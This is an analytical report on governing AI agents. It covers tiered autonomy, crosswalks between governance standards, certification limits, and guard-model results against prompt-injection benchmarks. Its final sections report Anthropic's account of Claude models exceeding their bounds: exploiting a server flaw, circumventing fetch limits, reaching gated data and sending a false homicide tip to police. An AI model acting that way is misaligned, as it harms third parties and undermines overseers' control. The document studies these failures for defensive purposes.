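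That advice fits Koch's criteria well, but the two differ on rules that are hard to define. Koch would send ambiguous decisions to a person. IMDA thinks a safeguard that itself uses an AI model can be the most effective choice, for instance for detecting harmful content, which takes many forms. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* takes a similar approach, with fixed rules for clear cases and a language model to assess ambiguous ones. A model can check far more actions than a person can, but a hidden instruction that works on the agent might also work on the model checking it. The paper illustrates its approach with an email agent but doesn't evaluate it empirically.

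### Two companies that combine the layers

Dayos, a company that sells automation software, replaced its internal IT ticketing system with an agent. Before launch, it scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether it was realistic for a person to review each step. The scores put each type into one of three tiers:

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
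|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Propose a solution and carry it out once the user confirms; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between systems, updates to the chart of accounts | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Software releases, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

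This is an example of a governance decision determining a technical control. People at Dayos judged how much risk each kind of work carried, and their judgement set how much freedom the agent has. Dayos and Koch both consider whether a mistake is reversible, Dayos to decide how much the agent may do alone and Koch to decide where to put a check.

The tiers overlap, though. Dayos puts access requests in tier 1, which it considers fully reversible, and permission changes in tier 3, but granting access usually changes a permission. And if the agent wrongly opens a confidential folder to an employee, Dayos can revoke the access but can't undo the disclosure. The audit might not catch the mistake for two weeks, or at all, since it covers only a sample.

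Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets out which employee records the agent can use, the rates for compulsory contributions, the limits on expense claims and a ceiling for the total bank transfer, equal to the sum of base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it, and a tamper-proof ledger records each step. The hardware also holds salaries and bank details and never passes them to the agent, so an attacker who takes over the agent cannot steal them from it.

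Almost every element of Koch's tuple is present. The payroll agent acts, the credential supplies the conditions, the hardware allows or denies the action, and the ledger holds the evidence. The human resources director, who sets the limits, is the natural owner. Because the director has to issue a new credential every month, an old limit can't stay in force just because everyone has forgotten it. But the arrangement enforces only the limits in the credential. If the agent approved a false expense claim below the cap and in a permitted category, every check would pass.

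Both accounts offer useful designs but only weak evidence that those designs are safe. Dayos and Terminal 3 each make the kind of technology they describe, so they have a reason to present it favourably. Terminal 3 reports no results. Dayos reports that the change took 45 days and cut its licence costs by $121,000 a year, but gives no error rate for the agent or the system it replaced.

### When everyone thinks someone else has dealt with it

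Layers can make it easier to overlook a risk. At the manufacturer, the compliance team might assume that the engineers' gateway checks any change to a supplier's bank details. The engineers might assume that the finance department phones the supplier, and finance might assume that nobody can change the details without approval from compliance. A fraudulent change could then succeed even if each team did its own job properly. If a single team were responsible for all the checks, nobody could assume that the problem belonged to someone else.

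IMDA acknowledges that accountability can become diffuse when several parties develop and use an agent, and recommends dividing responsibilities clearly within the organisation and with its suppliers. Outside suppliers make the problem worse. In a case study, the pharmaceutical company MSD notes that each vendor of an agent platform tests its product within its own system, so no one may have thoroughly tested actions that cross platforms. MSD therefore confines each vendor's agents to that vendor's own platform by default. This removes many of the untested combinations but also prevents some useful automation.

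Koch replies that every control must have specified evidence and a named owner. If the manufacturer wrote a tuple for changes to bank details, it would have to name one department as the owner, and the three teams would discover that they had been relying on each other. Requiring evidence also helps, because an owner who has to produce a record of phone calls to suppliers will soon notice if nobody is making them.

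This is a good reply for risks that someone has written down. A risk that nobody has turned into a tuple has no owner, and its absence from a list of controls is easy to miss. The company can reduce this problem by working from its risks to its controls, as well as from its objectives. It could go through the risks in ARC's register that apply to the purchasing agent and find a tuple for each or record why there is none. Risks that arise from a combination of capabilities would still need separate thought.

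### Whether a small organisation can run both

The layered approach may also require more staff than a small organisation has. IMDA's example of how to divide responsibilities includes senior leaders, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users. In another case study, PwC Singapore divides accountability for an agent that drafts sections of internal reports among four roles: the owner of the use case, a technology risk team, the developers and the staff who review the drafts. In a ten-person firm, one or two people might fill all these roles, leaving nobody to check their work independently.

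The usual answer is to match the effort to the risk. MSD sorts its agents into five levels of agency based on factors such as what they can do, what data they use and how closely people oversee them. Agents at the lower levels go through a lightweight process, those in the middle need an impact assessment, and those at the higher levels can require an architecture review and further testing. MSD is also building a runtime policy check into its AI gateway and won't enable the higher levels of autonomy until that check is in place. MSD's example shows that one organisation can vary the effort between agents, but a small firm might still struggle to manage even the lightweight process, which MSD's specialists presumably designed and maintain.

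Koch's method requires 35 short entries, seven for each of five requirements, which the owner of a small firm could fill in during an afternoon. Building the mechanisms behind them is much harder. Most firms without their own engineers can't build signed decision records, an approval log that nobody can alter and a system for replaying the agent's actions, so a small firm would depend on whatever its supplier provides.

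The certified AI startup that Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied shows that a small company can adopt a formal framework. But that company's business is building AI, and a small manufacturer would probably find both the technical controls and the governance framework harder to adopt.

The best option for a small firm may be to give the agent less to do. IMDA recommends narrowing an agent's use when a supplier's product lacks adequate security features, for example by keeping the agent away from sensitive data. If the agent could only draft orders for the owner to send, the firm would no longer need an approval gate, a payment limit or most of the replay system, and the owner would remain responsible for every order as usual. The firm would save less time than it hoped, and the owner would have to keep reading the drafts carefully even after many had been fine.

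## What mappings and certificates prove

A small manufacturer that can't build its own controls may have to judge a purchasing agent partly by the supplier's paperwork. Suppose the supplier sends a certificate and a crosswalk that links the agent's technical controls to NIST's AI framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act. Both are useful, but a crosswalk only compares texts, and a certificate covers only what the auditors examined, which may not have included the agent.

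### How to make a crosswalk

*Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) sets out NIST's method. It notes that many mappings record only that two items are related. A table might link one standard's identity governance control to the account management control in SP 800-53 without indicating whether the two are equivalent, one is part of the other, or they only overlap, so anyone who needs to know still has to read both documents.

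Under NIST's method, the mapper first writes down who will use the mapping and why, what kinds of items it links, in which direction, and how complete it will be. The mapper then chooses a style of relationship. One style borrows from set theory. It treats each item as a set containing everything the item covers, and it allows five relationships. For example, here is how five invented rules relate to the rule "log every order the agent places":

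| Invented rule | Relationship to "log every order the agent places" |
|---|---|
| Keep a record of each order from the agent | Equal |
| Log the agent's orders above $5,000 | Subset of |
| Log everything the agent does | Superset of |
| Log the agent's emails and its orders above $5,000 | Intersects with |
| Train buyers to negotiate | No relationship |

The mapper also has to give a rationale for each relationship. A syntactic rationale compares the wording of the two items, a semantic one compares their meaning, and a functional one compares the results of carrying them out. The choice of rationale can change which relationship the mapper records. For example, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework has an item on credentials for authorised "devices, users, and processes", and its Privacy Framework has nearly the same item for "individuals, processes, and devices". The two items only intersect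 when compared by wording, but they are equal in meaning if "users" and "individuals" mean the same thing in their respective documents.

Scarfone and colleagues recommend this style for documents whose items mostly match or fit inside each other, such as two versions of one standard. It is less useful when most pairs merely intersect, because readers can't tell from "intersects with" what the two items share. Most pairings of technical controls with governance requirements are likely to be of this kind, since the controls are usually mechanisms and the requirements are usually activities.

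### The Secure Controls Framework and ISO/IEC 42001

The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) ISO 42001:2024* (2026) applies NIST's method to the ISO standard. The framework is a large catalogue of security and compliance controls. Each row of the mapping pairs an ISO item with a control from the catalogue and gives a rationale, a relationship and a strength score. These entries all use the functional rationale:

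| ISO/IEC 42001 item | Control in the catalogue | Relationship | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 AI management system | AI governance | Subset of | 10 |
| A.6.2.6 Operation and monitoring | Monitoring after deployment | Intersects with | 5 |
| A.6.2.8 Event logs | Documentation for administrators | Intersects with | 5 |
| 5.0 Leadership | None | No relationship | 0 |

"Leadership" in the last row is a chapter heading. The mapping deals with the requirements under it separately, so the row isn't a gap.

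The first row gives little information about how a company would meet the ISO requirement, even though it looks like the best match. The catalogue's AI governance control requires a company to have effective policies, processes, procedures and practices for managing AI risk. That is broad enough to cover almost any governance requirement, and the mapping also places ISO's requirements on organisational context, interested parties and leadership under it.

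The entry for event logs is the most worrying because none of the six controls it lists is about recording events. They cover change management during development, service delivery, operating procedures, guidelines for secure use, product management and documentation for administrators. The same six appear beside ISO's separate requirement for technical documentation, so this may be a copying mistake. A company that relied on these links could document its agent thoroughly without ever turning on the agent's logs.

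The strength score doesn't help a reader find such errors, because the link from event logs to administrator documentation scores 5, the same as the much more sensible link from ISO's monitoring control to monitoring after deployment.

Mappers also bring their own opinions. A note in the mapping says that ISO's requirement to consider climate change has nothing to do with cybersecurity and serves "to push a political agenda". The mapping still links the clause to a control on environmental impact. Scarfone and colleagues advise mappers to have other experts review a sample early, which reduces the effect of individual bias and might also have caught the event log entry.

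### One control against four documents

Take the control "detect prompt injection in incoming web content". Before the purchasing agent acts on a web page, a detector scans the page for hidden instructions and flags anything suspicious. The detector doesn't block the page, which takes a separate control. Comparing the results of carrying out each item, a reasonable mapping would be:

| Requirement | What it asks for | How the detector relates to it | What the detector leaves unmet |
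|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI framework, Measure 2.7 | Evaluate and document the system's security and resilience | Intersects with | Tests of the detector and the rest of the system, and of recovery after an attack |
| ISO/IEC 42001, control A.6.2.6 | Define and document what the system needs in operation, including monitoring, repairs, updates and support | Intersects with | Performance monitoring, repairs, updates, support and the documentation itself |
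| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in a high-risk system | Subset of, if the system is high-risk | Accuracy, robustness, other kinds of attack, and preventing or responding to attacks |
| SP 800-53, control SI-4 | Monitor for attacks and unauthorised connections, analyse the findings and report them | Subset of | Monitoring everything other than web content, analysis and reporting |

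The link to Measure 2.7 is the weakest. The detector's alerts can contribute evidence to a security evaluation, but the manufacturer could run the detector for years without evaluating it or learning what share of attacks it misses. A strict mapper could fairly choose "no relationship", while a plain crosswalk would probably link the two because both concern security.

The ISO control calls for the company to plan for the operation of the whole system, but doesn't specifically require it to look for hidden instructions in web pages. The detector looks for those instructions, which is a small part of the monitoring, and does none of the planning.

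Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems. The purchasing agent probably isn't one, so the article probably creates no duty that the detector could help meet. If the company used a similar agent to rank job applicants and let it read their personal websites, the detector would be one of the cybersecurity measures that the article calls for, but it would not show that the rankings were accurate.

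SI-4 is the closest match, since spotting an attempted attack is part of monitoring a system for attacks. The detector is better labelled an "example of" SI-4, meaning one of several ways to achieve part of its goal, than "integral to" it, which would mean that nobody could achieve SI-4 without the detector. SI-4 lets each organisation set its own monitoring objectives, so an agency whose systems never read web pages could meet it without this detector. Scarfone and colleagues give a table for converting set-theory relationships into ones that describe how one item supports another. The table converts "subset of" to "integral to", but they warn that context can affect these conversions.

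The supplier could therefore truthfully map its detector to three of these documents for the purchasing agent, and to all four for the recruitment agent, even though the detector fully satisfies none of them. The mapping would be the same whether the detector caught 95% of attacks or 5%.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) gives a measured example of this last problem. It links a single risk, the leakage of personal information, to seven outside frameworks. It then applies its grading method to published benchmark results for an early version of GPT-4, in which researchers put email addresses into the model's context and tried to make it reveal them. The model revealed none when they just asked, 51% after they showed it one example of a model disclosing such information, and 84% after three examples. The links to the seven frameworks are the same for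 all three results. GPT-4 is old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models, but a company would need figures like these to know whether a control works.

### Why links do not chain

Mapping each document to one large catalogue and having software link the documents through it takes less work than mapping every control to every framework, but it can link documents that have nothing in common. For example, if document A contains the numbers 1 and 2, catalogue B contains 2 and 3, and document C contains 3 and 4, then A and C each overlap B but not each other.

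The event log entry shows how this could go wrong. The Secure Controls Framework links ISO's event log requirement to its own control on documentation for administrators. If a third document required suppliers to provide an installation guide, that requirement would correctly overlap with the documentation control. Software that followed both links would connect event logs to the installation guide, and might report that a company with a good guide had partly dealt with logging.

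Some chains do hold. The result depends on the two relationships:

| A to B | B to C | What follows for A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Subset of | Subset of | A is a subset of C |
| Superset of | Intersects with | They share something |
| Intersects with | Subset of | They share something |
| Subset of | Intersects with | Nothing certain |
| Intersects with | Intersects with | Nothing certain |

For example, the prompt injection detector is a subset of SI-4. SI-4 also requires the organisation to obtain a legal opinion on its monitoring, so it overlaps with a company rule on taking legal advice, but the detector and that rule have nothing in common.

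Even the chains that hold in theory depend on both mappers having read B the same way and used the same rationale. Scarfone and colleagues similarly warn that, in mappings that record support, A may support B in a different way than B supports C.

Dhiman accepts that a company can use one library of controls for several frameworks, but would link every control directly to its source in each framework and to the evidence for it. A control that satisfies ISO/IEC 42001 for the whole organisation doesn't automatically meet a duty that the AI Act attaches to one system. Dhiman would also keep each framework's risk assessment separate. A recruitment agent might pose modest risk under NIST's approach and still be high-risk in law, and averaging the two assessments would hide a legal obligation.

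### What published crosswalks find

The Eticas taxonomy, produced by an AI auditing company, links its risks to 18 outside frameworks. Galdon Clavell and colleagues summarise the links for eight categories of risk. The scoring is generous, because a framework needs a close or exact match for only one risk in a category to get the top mark for that category.

Even so, only five of the 18 frameworks get the top mark for covering risks specific to AI agents. Three of those five are about agents: the AIUC-1 certification standard, an agent profile from the Cloud Security Alliance and a list of agent risks from OWASP. NIST's AI framework, the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001 all have close matches on privacy and bias. On agent risks, NIST's framework and the EU AI Act have only weaker matches, and ISO/IEC 42001 is among the 11 frameworks with none.

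Galdon Clavell and colleagues claim in their caption to these results that only purpose-built frameworks cover agent risks. That is too strong, because the other two frameworks with top marks are IBM's AI Risk Atlas and AIR 2024, a general taxonomy based on government regulations and company policies. The manufacturer can make more use of the narrower finding that the three governance documents it is most likely to encounter have no close match for the risks specific to its agent.

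ISO's blank entry means that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't single out agent risks, but a company that follows the standard properly should still find them. The standard consists mostly of activities, such as carrying out an impact assessment, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues deliberately avoid treating an activity as equivalent to a harm. Its risk assessment applies to agents as much as to any other AI system. Eticas's own auditors made the links by hand, and the company has a commercial interest in showing that existing frameworks need a supplement. Galdon Clavell and colleagues do describe the links as tentative, however, and they report that their own list covers seven of the 12 risk areas in NIST's generative AI profile directly and four in part, and misses intellectual property.

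Adrian Saxton, who wrote the AI Adoption Controls Framework, reports more encouraging results. In *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, Saxton (2026) compares that framework's controls with the 72 subcategories of NIST's. The controls meet 47 subcategories directly and the other 25 in part. Saxton drafted the mapping with AI assistance on 9 November 2026 and reviewed it the next day.

The count assumes that an organisation has reached Level 3 on the framework's scale, so adopting it at a lower level may achieve less. "Directly" is also Saxton's judgement about Saxton's own controls. The partial entries are perhaps more informative, because they show what is missing. NIST asks organisations to plan continuous monitoring and periodic review of their risk management process. Saxton lists three relevant controls but concludes that monitoring between audits, with defined roles, is still missing. A table that only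 counted links would have made this item look well covered.

Judging by the notes, Saxton took some care and rated ten of the entries at only medium confidence. A stronger check would be for two people with no stake in the framework to map it separately and compare their answers. If one counted 47 direct matches and the other 30, readers would know how much of the figure depends on judgement.

### Three things that an auditor can certify

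A certificate should be better evidence than a crosswalk, because someone has looked at more than documents from a standards body. But certificates differ in what they cover:

| Basis for the certificate or legal claim | What an assessor examines | What the manufacturer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's processes for managing AI | How any particular agent behaves |
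| AIUC-1 | An agent, its code and logs, and the organisation's controls | How the agent behaves with the manufacturer's data and permissions |
| Harmonised standards under the EU AI Act | Whether a high-risk system meets legal requirements | Whether an agent outside the high-risk category is safe |

Accredited bodies issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, which typically last three years, with a surveillance audit each year. A supplier could replace the model behind its agent several times in that period and keep its certificate. This can be acceptable, because the certificate is meant to be evidence of a process for handling such changes. A supplier with a good process is more likely to notice if a new model makes worse purchasing decisions, but the manufacturer would need other evidence to find out whether it does.

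AIUC-1 comes closer to assessing the agent itself. Its requirements include control B006, to "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions". Joshi and colleagues use this control as an example of a standard that sets a goal without specifying how software should enforce it, but the agent is tested against that goal. AIUC, the company behind the standard, also ties insurance to its certificates.

The audit firm Sensiba, which sells AIUC-1 audits, says that an accredited auditor reviews the production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent is then tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. It calls AIUC-1 the only certification that requires both. The British standards body BSI says in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* that its part of the work is to audit the organisation's governance, policies, processes and operational controls. AIUC accredits the auditors itself, whereas ISO certification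 relies on separate accreditation bodies. The vendor chooses its auditor and which agent to submit.

Thousands of prompts is a serious test, but passing it leaves more room for failure than the number suggests. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent resists all 3,000 prompts in a test. If later attacks resemble the test prompts and each has the same independent chance of success, the result is still consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a success rate of about 0.1%. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 1,000 malicious emails succeeds is:

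1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The purchasing agent could therefore pass the test and still have a 63% chance of falling for at least one of those emails. That estimate assumes the attacks are similar, which is optimistic because real attackers change their methods when one fails. Sensiba says the standard's maintainers update it quarterly, which should help the requirements keep up, but a buyer still needs to check which version a certificate refers to and whether the agent has changed since it was certified.

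Conformity with the AI Act is a legal question that neither certificate settles. Dhiman calls it a category error to treat a voluntary certificate as proof of compliance with the law. The intended link is Article 40, under which a system that conforms to a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request, and the presumption applies once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal.

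In mid-2026 Dhiman described the standards as still to come, and in July Galdon Clavell and colleagues also wrote of them in the future tense. Their delay was one of the stated reasons for postponing the Act's high-risk duties. Without the standards, a supplier can still show conformity, but it has to do so requirement by requirement. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may supply useful records for this, but it does not give the supplier the legal presumption of conformity.

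### Assurance for a single agent

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, working draft, September 2026) makes the fullest argument that a certified organisation may still have an unreliable agent. Mike Hsu, a former acting head of the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is now at MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. Hsu and colleagues argue that NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are used to examine an institution, while the operational risk arises in a particular deployment, meaning one combination of model, tools, credentials and settings. For example, an agent with read-only access in a test environment poses a different risk from the same product with production credentials.

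Their alternative is an Agent Reliability Profile, which states where one deployed agent works reliably and gives the evidence. They write the scope of deployment D as a tuple:

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

For the purchasing agent, it might look like this:

| Element | Meaning | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| T | How much the agent does on its own, from T0 to T4 | T3: handles whole orders and asks a buyer for help when unsure |
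| O | The setting in which it works | Standard parts from approved suppliers |
| A⁺ | Actions it may take | Read quotes, email suppliers, issue orders |
| A⁻ | Actions it may not take | Add suppliers, change bank details, create other agents |
| C | The controls that contain it | $10,000 cap, prompt injection detector, complete logs |

Testers can disprove such a claim by showing that the agent's credentials would let it add a supplier, or that the detector appears in the documentation but not in the running system. They can also check the autonomy tier against the logs. If a company claims T2, in which a person approves every material action, but the reviewer approves everything within seconds, the agent is working at a higher tier. A profile also sets minimum results, and the company cannot issue the profile if the agent fails any safety minimum, however well it does on average.

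The evidence comes in three levels. At Level 1, the company compiles the profile from its own documents. At Level 2, it tests the agent in its own environment, and at Level 3, a qualified independent assessor runs the same tests. The company can reach different levels for autonomy, setting, actions and controls, but the headline level is the lowest of the four, so thorough testing in one area can't hide an untested claim in another. If an assessor has verified everything about the purchasing agent except its controls, which the company has only described, the headline level is min(3, 3, 3, 1) = 1.

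A profile also expires much sooner than an ISO certificate. The two sample profiles in the paper last a month, or until a material change to the model, tools or controls. In another example, a vendor releases a new model version for a bank's payments agent, and the bank suspends the agent's profile until it retests the agent. The bank's governance committee sees the suspension the same day. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would normally remain valid after the same update.

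Hsu and colleagues' criticism of institutional assurance is sound, but profiles still need an institution to decide which tier is acceptable, pay for the tests and stop the agent when its profile lapses. They agree, and make governance responsible for setting the risk appetite. They also exclude fairness and compliance with consumer law from profiles, so a profile wouldn't show whether the agent treats small suppliers fairly.

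The proposal is also largely untested. Levels 1 and 2 are self-assessments, and nobody has settled who would qualify as an independent assessor for Level 3. Hsu and colleagues plan to start by checking whether two institutions describe the same agent in the same words. This is a sensible test, and every crosswalk could use it too.

Monthly profiles would be a heavy burden for a small manufacturer. Hsu and colleagues suggest that a platform for building agents could have its own profile limiting what any agent on the platform can do. Each customer's agent would inherit those limits, and the platform could generate most of a Level 1 profile automatically. This could make profiles practical for small firms, but a flaw in the platform's controls would undermine every profile that relied on them.

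### The auditors promised to the White House

Six AI companies have promised to hire outside auditors: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The White House said on 3 December that they had agreed to do this and form internal safety teams by 31 December (Reuters, December 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI), voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump on 29 September.

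Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the companies are supposed to have hired their auditors. An auditor can use that month to learn how a company works, but can't check it against standards that don't yet exist.

The value of the audits will depend largely on what those standards require. If they mostly require policies, committees and records, the audits will resemble ISO/IEC 42001 certification and reveal little about how a model or agent behaves. If they require tests with published pass marks, the results will be more informative and easier to compare. The auditors could instead check each company against its own safety policy, but a company with an undemanding policy would then pass more easily. In every case, the audits' value would also depend on whether auditors can publish their findings and whether a company can replace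 an auditor who finds too many problems.

Even a demanding audit would examine only the developers. Hsu and colleagues use evidence about a model or product to inform the assessment of a deployed agent, never to replace it. The manufacturer could reasonably trust a model more if it came from a company that had passed such an audit, but it would still have to check whether its own agent can change a supplier's bank details.

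## How much risk technical controls leave

The manufacturer can confirm that an agent's controls are installed and running and still not know how often they will fail. In an invented example, the purchasing agent receives 1,000 hostile emails a year, and two filters check each one. One filter catches 90% of attacks and the other catches 80%. Even with these figures, the manufacturer can't work out how many attacks will reach the agent.

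The better filter misses 100 of the emails. The total then depends on how many of those 100 the other filter misses too:

attacks that get through = 1,000 × 0.1 × share of the better filter's misses that the other filter also misses

When the better filter misses 100 attacks, the number that get through depends on how many of them the other filter also misses. If the filters' misses are independent, the other filter misses 20% of these attacks, the same share as for any other hostile email, and 20 get through. If it misses 60%, 60 get through. If it misses them all, all 100 get through, and the company has gained nothing by adding it. Finding out which figure is closest would require running both filters on the same attacks and counting the ones that both missed.

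### Why filters miss the same attacks

Developers often train filters on similar collections of known attacks, so the filters learn to recognise similar wording and may all miss an attack unlike anything in those collections. Attackers also tend to reuse what has worked before, and an email that got past one popular filter has a good chance of getting past similar filters. Both effects move the total closer to 100.

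*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as guards that judge an agent's tool calls before they run. Two of them, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, are general safety filters for language models. They recognised 81% and 85% of the unsafe calls in a test set built around malicious user requests, but only 22% and 2% of those in a set built around prompt injection.

That second set contained 352 unsafe calls, of which Qwen3Guard caught about six. Adding it to Llama Guard could have stopped at most that many more, so at least 269 of the 352 would have got past both. This calculation doesn't depend on why the filters missed the calls, so it can't measure how much similar training leads to shared misses. Still, two reputable filters that did well on one kind of attack both failed on another.

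A different kind of control may help more than a third filter. Suppose all 1,000 emails ask for a change of bank details, and the manufacturer phones the supplier before making any change. If the call exposes 90% of the forgeries that reach it, the worst case falls from 100 forgeries to 10. The call can also fail, for example if the buyer dials the number in the forged email, but such failures have little to do with how the attacker worded the instructions to the agent.

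### Limiting the damage

Restricting what an agent can do after it reads a hostile email doesn't make the attack any less likely to succeed. It reduces the loss when the attack does succeed. Suppose each successful attack produces one fraudulent order at the agent's spending cap:

| Cap on each order | Loss if 20 attacks get through | Loss if 100 get through |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
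| $500 | $10,000 | $50,000 |

The number of successful attacks is the same in both rows. But the worst-case loss with the lower cap is a quarter of the best-case loss with the higher one, so the company can greatly reduce its losses without knowing how much the filters' misses overlap. The lower cap also works whether or not the attack is recognised.

If an agent could not place orders above $500, buyers would have to place those orders themselves. The agent would still need a limit on its total spending, because it could split a large order into smaller ones. Some restrictions, such as removing web access, also reduce how often an agent encounters hostile instructions.

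### What one guardrail achieved

Mou and colleagues also built a guard model, TS-Guard. It reads the user's request, the agent's steps so far and the tool call the agent proposes next. It assesses whether the request is harmful, whether the call is linked to an injected instruction and whether the call is safe. A second part, TS-Flow, gives this assessment to the agent before the call runs, so the agent can choose a different action and continue its task.

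They tested the combination on agents running GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen2.5-14B. The attacks came from AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench (ASB), two benchmarks from 2024. In ASB's direct attacks the hostile instruction is in the user's message, and in its indirect attacks it is in something that a tool returns. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Test | Agent's model | No guardrail | With TS-Guard and TS-Flow |
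|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 56.2% | 1.2% |
| AgentDojo | Qwen2.5-14B | 17.6% | 1.8% |
| ASB, direct | GPT-4o | 82.3% | 6.8% |
| ASB, direct | Qwen2.5-14B | 95.3% | 7.3% |
| ASB, indirect | GPT-4o | 80.0% | 6.2% |
| ASB, indirect | Qwen2.5-14B | 86.5% | 7.0% |

Mou and colleagues report an average cut of 65% in harmful tool calls. That figure matches the average fall in percentage points, from about 70% of attacks succeeding to about 5%. Relative to the unguarded agent, the cut is between about 90% and 98%. Reading 65% as a relative cut would overstate the residual risk nearly fivefold, because it implies that about 24% of attacks succeed.

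These good results come from one guard model. When Mou and colleagues put another, Safiron, into the same system, 62% of ASB's direct attacks still succeeded against both agents. The amount of feedback also mattered. Of ASB's indirect attacks on the Qwen agent, 7% succeeded when the agent received TS-Guard's full assessment, and 26% when it received only the safety rating. Knowing that a system has a guardrail is therefore very little help in judging how much risk remains.

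Guardrails also stop legitimate work. Mou and colleagues compared TS-Flow with a system that ends the task when the guard detects an attack. With the GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo, ending the task let through 0.95% of attacks, compared with 1.16% for TS-Flow, but the agent completed only 21% of its legitimate tasks, compared with 43%. TS-Flow would be the better choice for most companies, but a bank moving large sums might still prefer to end the task, depending on its risk appetite.

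False alarms are part of the same trade-off. In the prompt injection set, GPT-4o caught all 352 unsafe calls when it acted as the guard, but the published scores imply that it also flagged 540 of the 868 safe ones. TS-Guard missed 37 unsafe calls and wrongly flagged 64 safe ones. At those rates, if the purchasing agent made 1,000 safe calls a day, it would trigger about 620 false alarms from GPT-4o or 74 from TS-Guard. The rates may well be lower in ordinary business, where fewer calls follow an attack, but even 74 a day would be a lot for one person to review carefully.

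The 5% average probably understates the risk from a real attacker. The benchmarks are older than TS-Guard, so their attacks weren't designed to defeat it, and TS-Guard's training data included other parts of ASB. Mou and colleagues add that an agent may not fully take in the guard's feedback. However, both agents use models from 2024, and a current model might resist more of the attacks without the guard. All of the tests involve an attacker or a malicious user, so they don't measure the harm an agent can do without either.

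### The false tip to Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes harm of this kind. On 9 October, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. The actions fell into four categories: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits in the tool that fetches web pages. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

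The sensitive form was for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", and on 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved homicide. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the form to say it might have information about the case. The tip was marked as spam and nobody forwarded it to the police. They learned of it only when Anthropic told them, and then found it in the site's records.

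Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. In most of the other cases, Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction when it should have stopped, which Anthropic calls persistence.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the report on the model's instructions, which banned logins, new accounts, purchases, destructive submissions and the entry of personal data but "did not rule out form submissions". The model left the name and contact fields empty. A better technical control could have stopped the tip, but the obvious one, a gateway that enforced these instructions exactly as written, would probably have let it through because the instructions themselves were flawed.

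Blocking every form would have worked, but search boxes are forms too, so it would also have stopped the model from doing much of its task. Holding each submission for a person to approve would have been slower but more precise. The safest option might have been to run the test on saved copies of web pages, where a submitted form doesn't reach a real website. Anthropic has since moved some of its public evaluations offline and switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring works reliably. This restricts the model's permissions and doesn't depend on predicting which form it will fill in next.

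Anthropic has also built tooling that blocked all of the reported cases when it tested them. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the test is weaker evidence of how the tooling would handle the next one. In late August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described an earlier control, a classifier that blocks an action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It looks for models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly obtain internet access. The model that sent the tip was supposed to be on the web and was filling in an ordinary form, so this classifier probably would not have intervened.

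### Eighty-one days

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. It told the police nine days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Anthropic's own report gives 8 October. Detecting and reporting the tip therefore took nearly twelve weeks. The police, who called the delay "unacceptable", put it at two months.

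The 72-day delay depended mainly on where people looked. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that most of the cases came to light in a review of transcripts that began in July. The review first focused on cybersecurity tests and only later covered other runs in which Claude had internet access. Software could have flagged the submission the same evening, but someone first had to decide that an ordinary web test needed monitoring, and someone had to be responsible for reading the alert.

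Faster detection limits damage, much as a spending cap does. If the purchasing agent placed one mistaken $500 order every day and nobody noticed for 72 days, the company would lose $36,000. With a weekly check, someone could intervene before the loss exceeded $3,500.

The last nine days are harder to judge. Anthropic says it told the police as soon as it finished its technical review. It is reasonable to check the facts before telling a police force that one of its tips is false, but Anthropic could also have sent a short warning first and the details later. A technical filter can't determine how much an organisation should verify before it tells the people affected. Someone needs the authority to decide that, preferably under a rule that sets a deadline.

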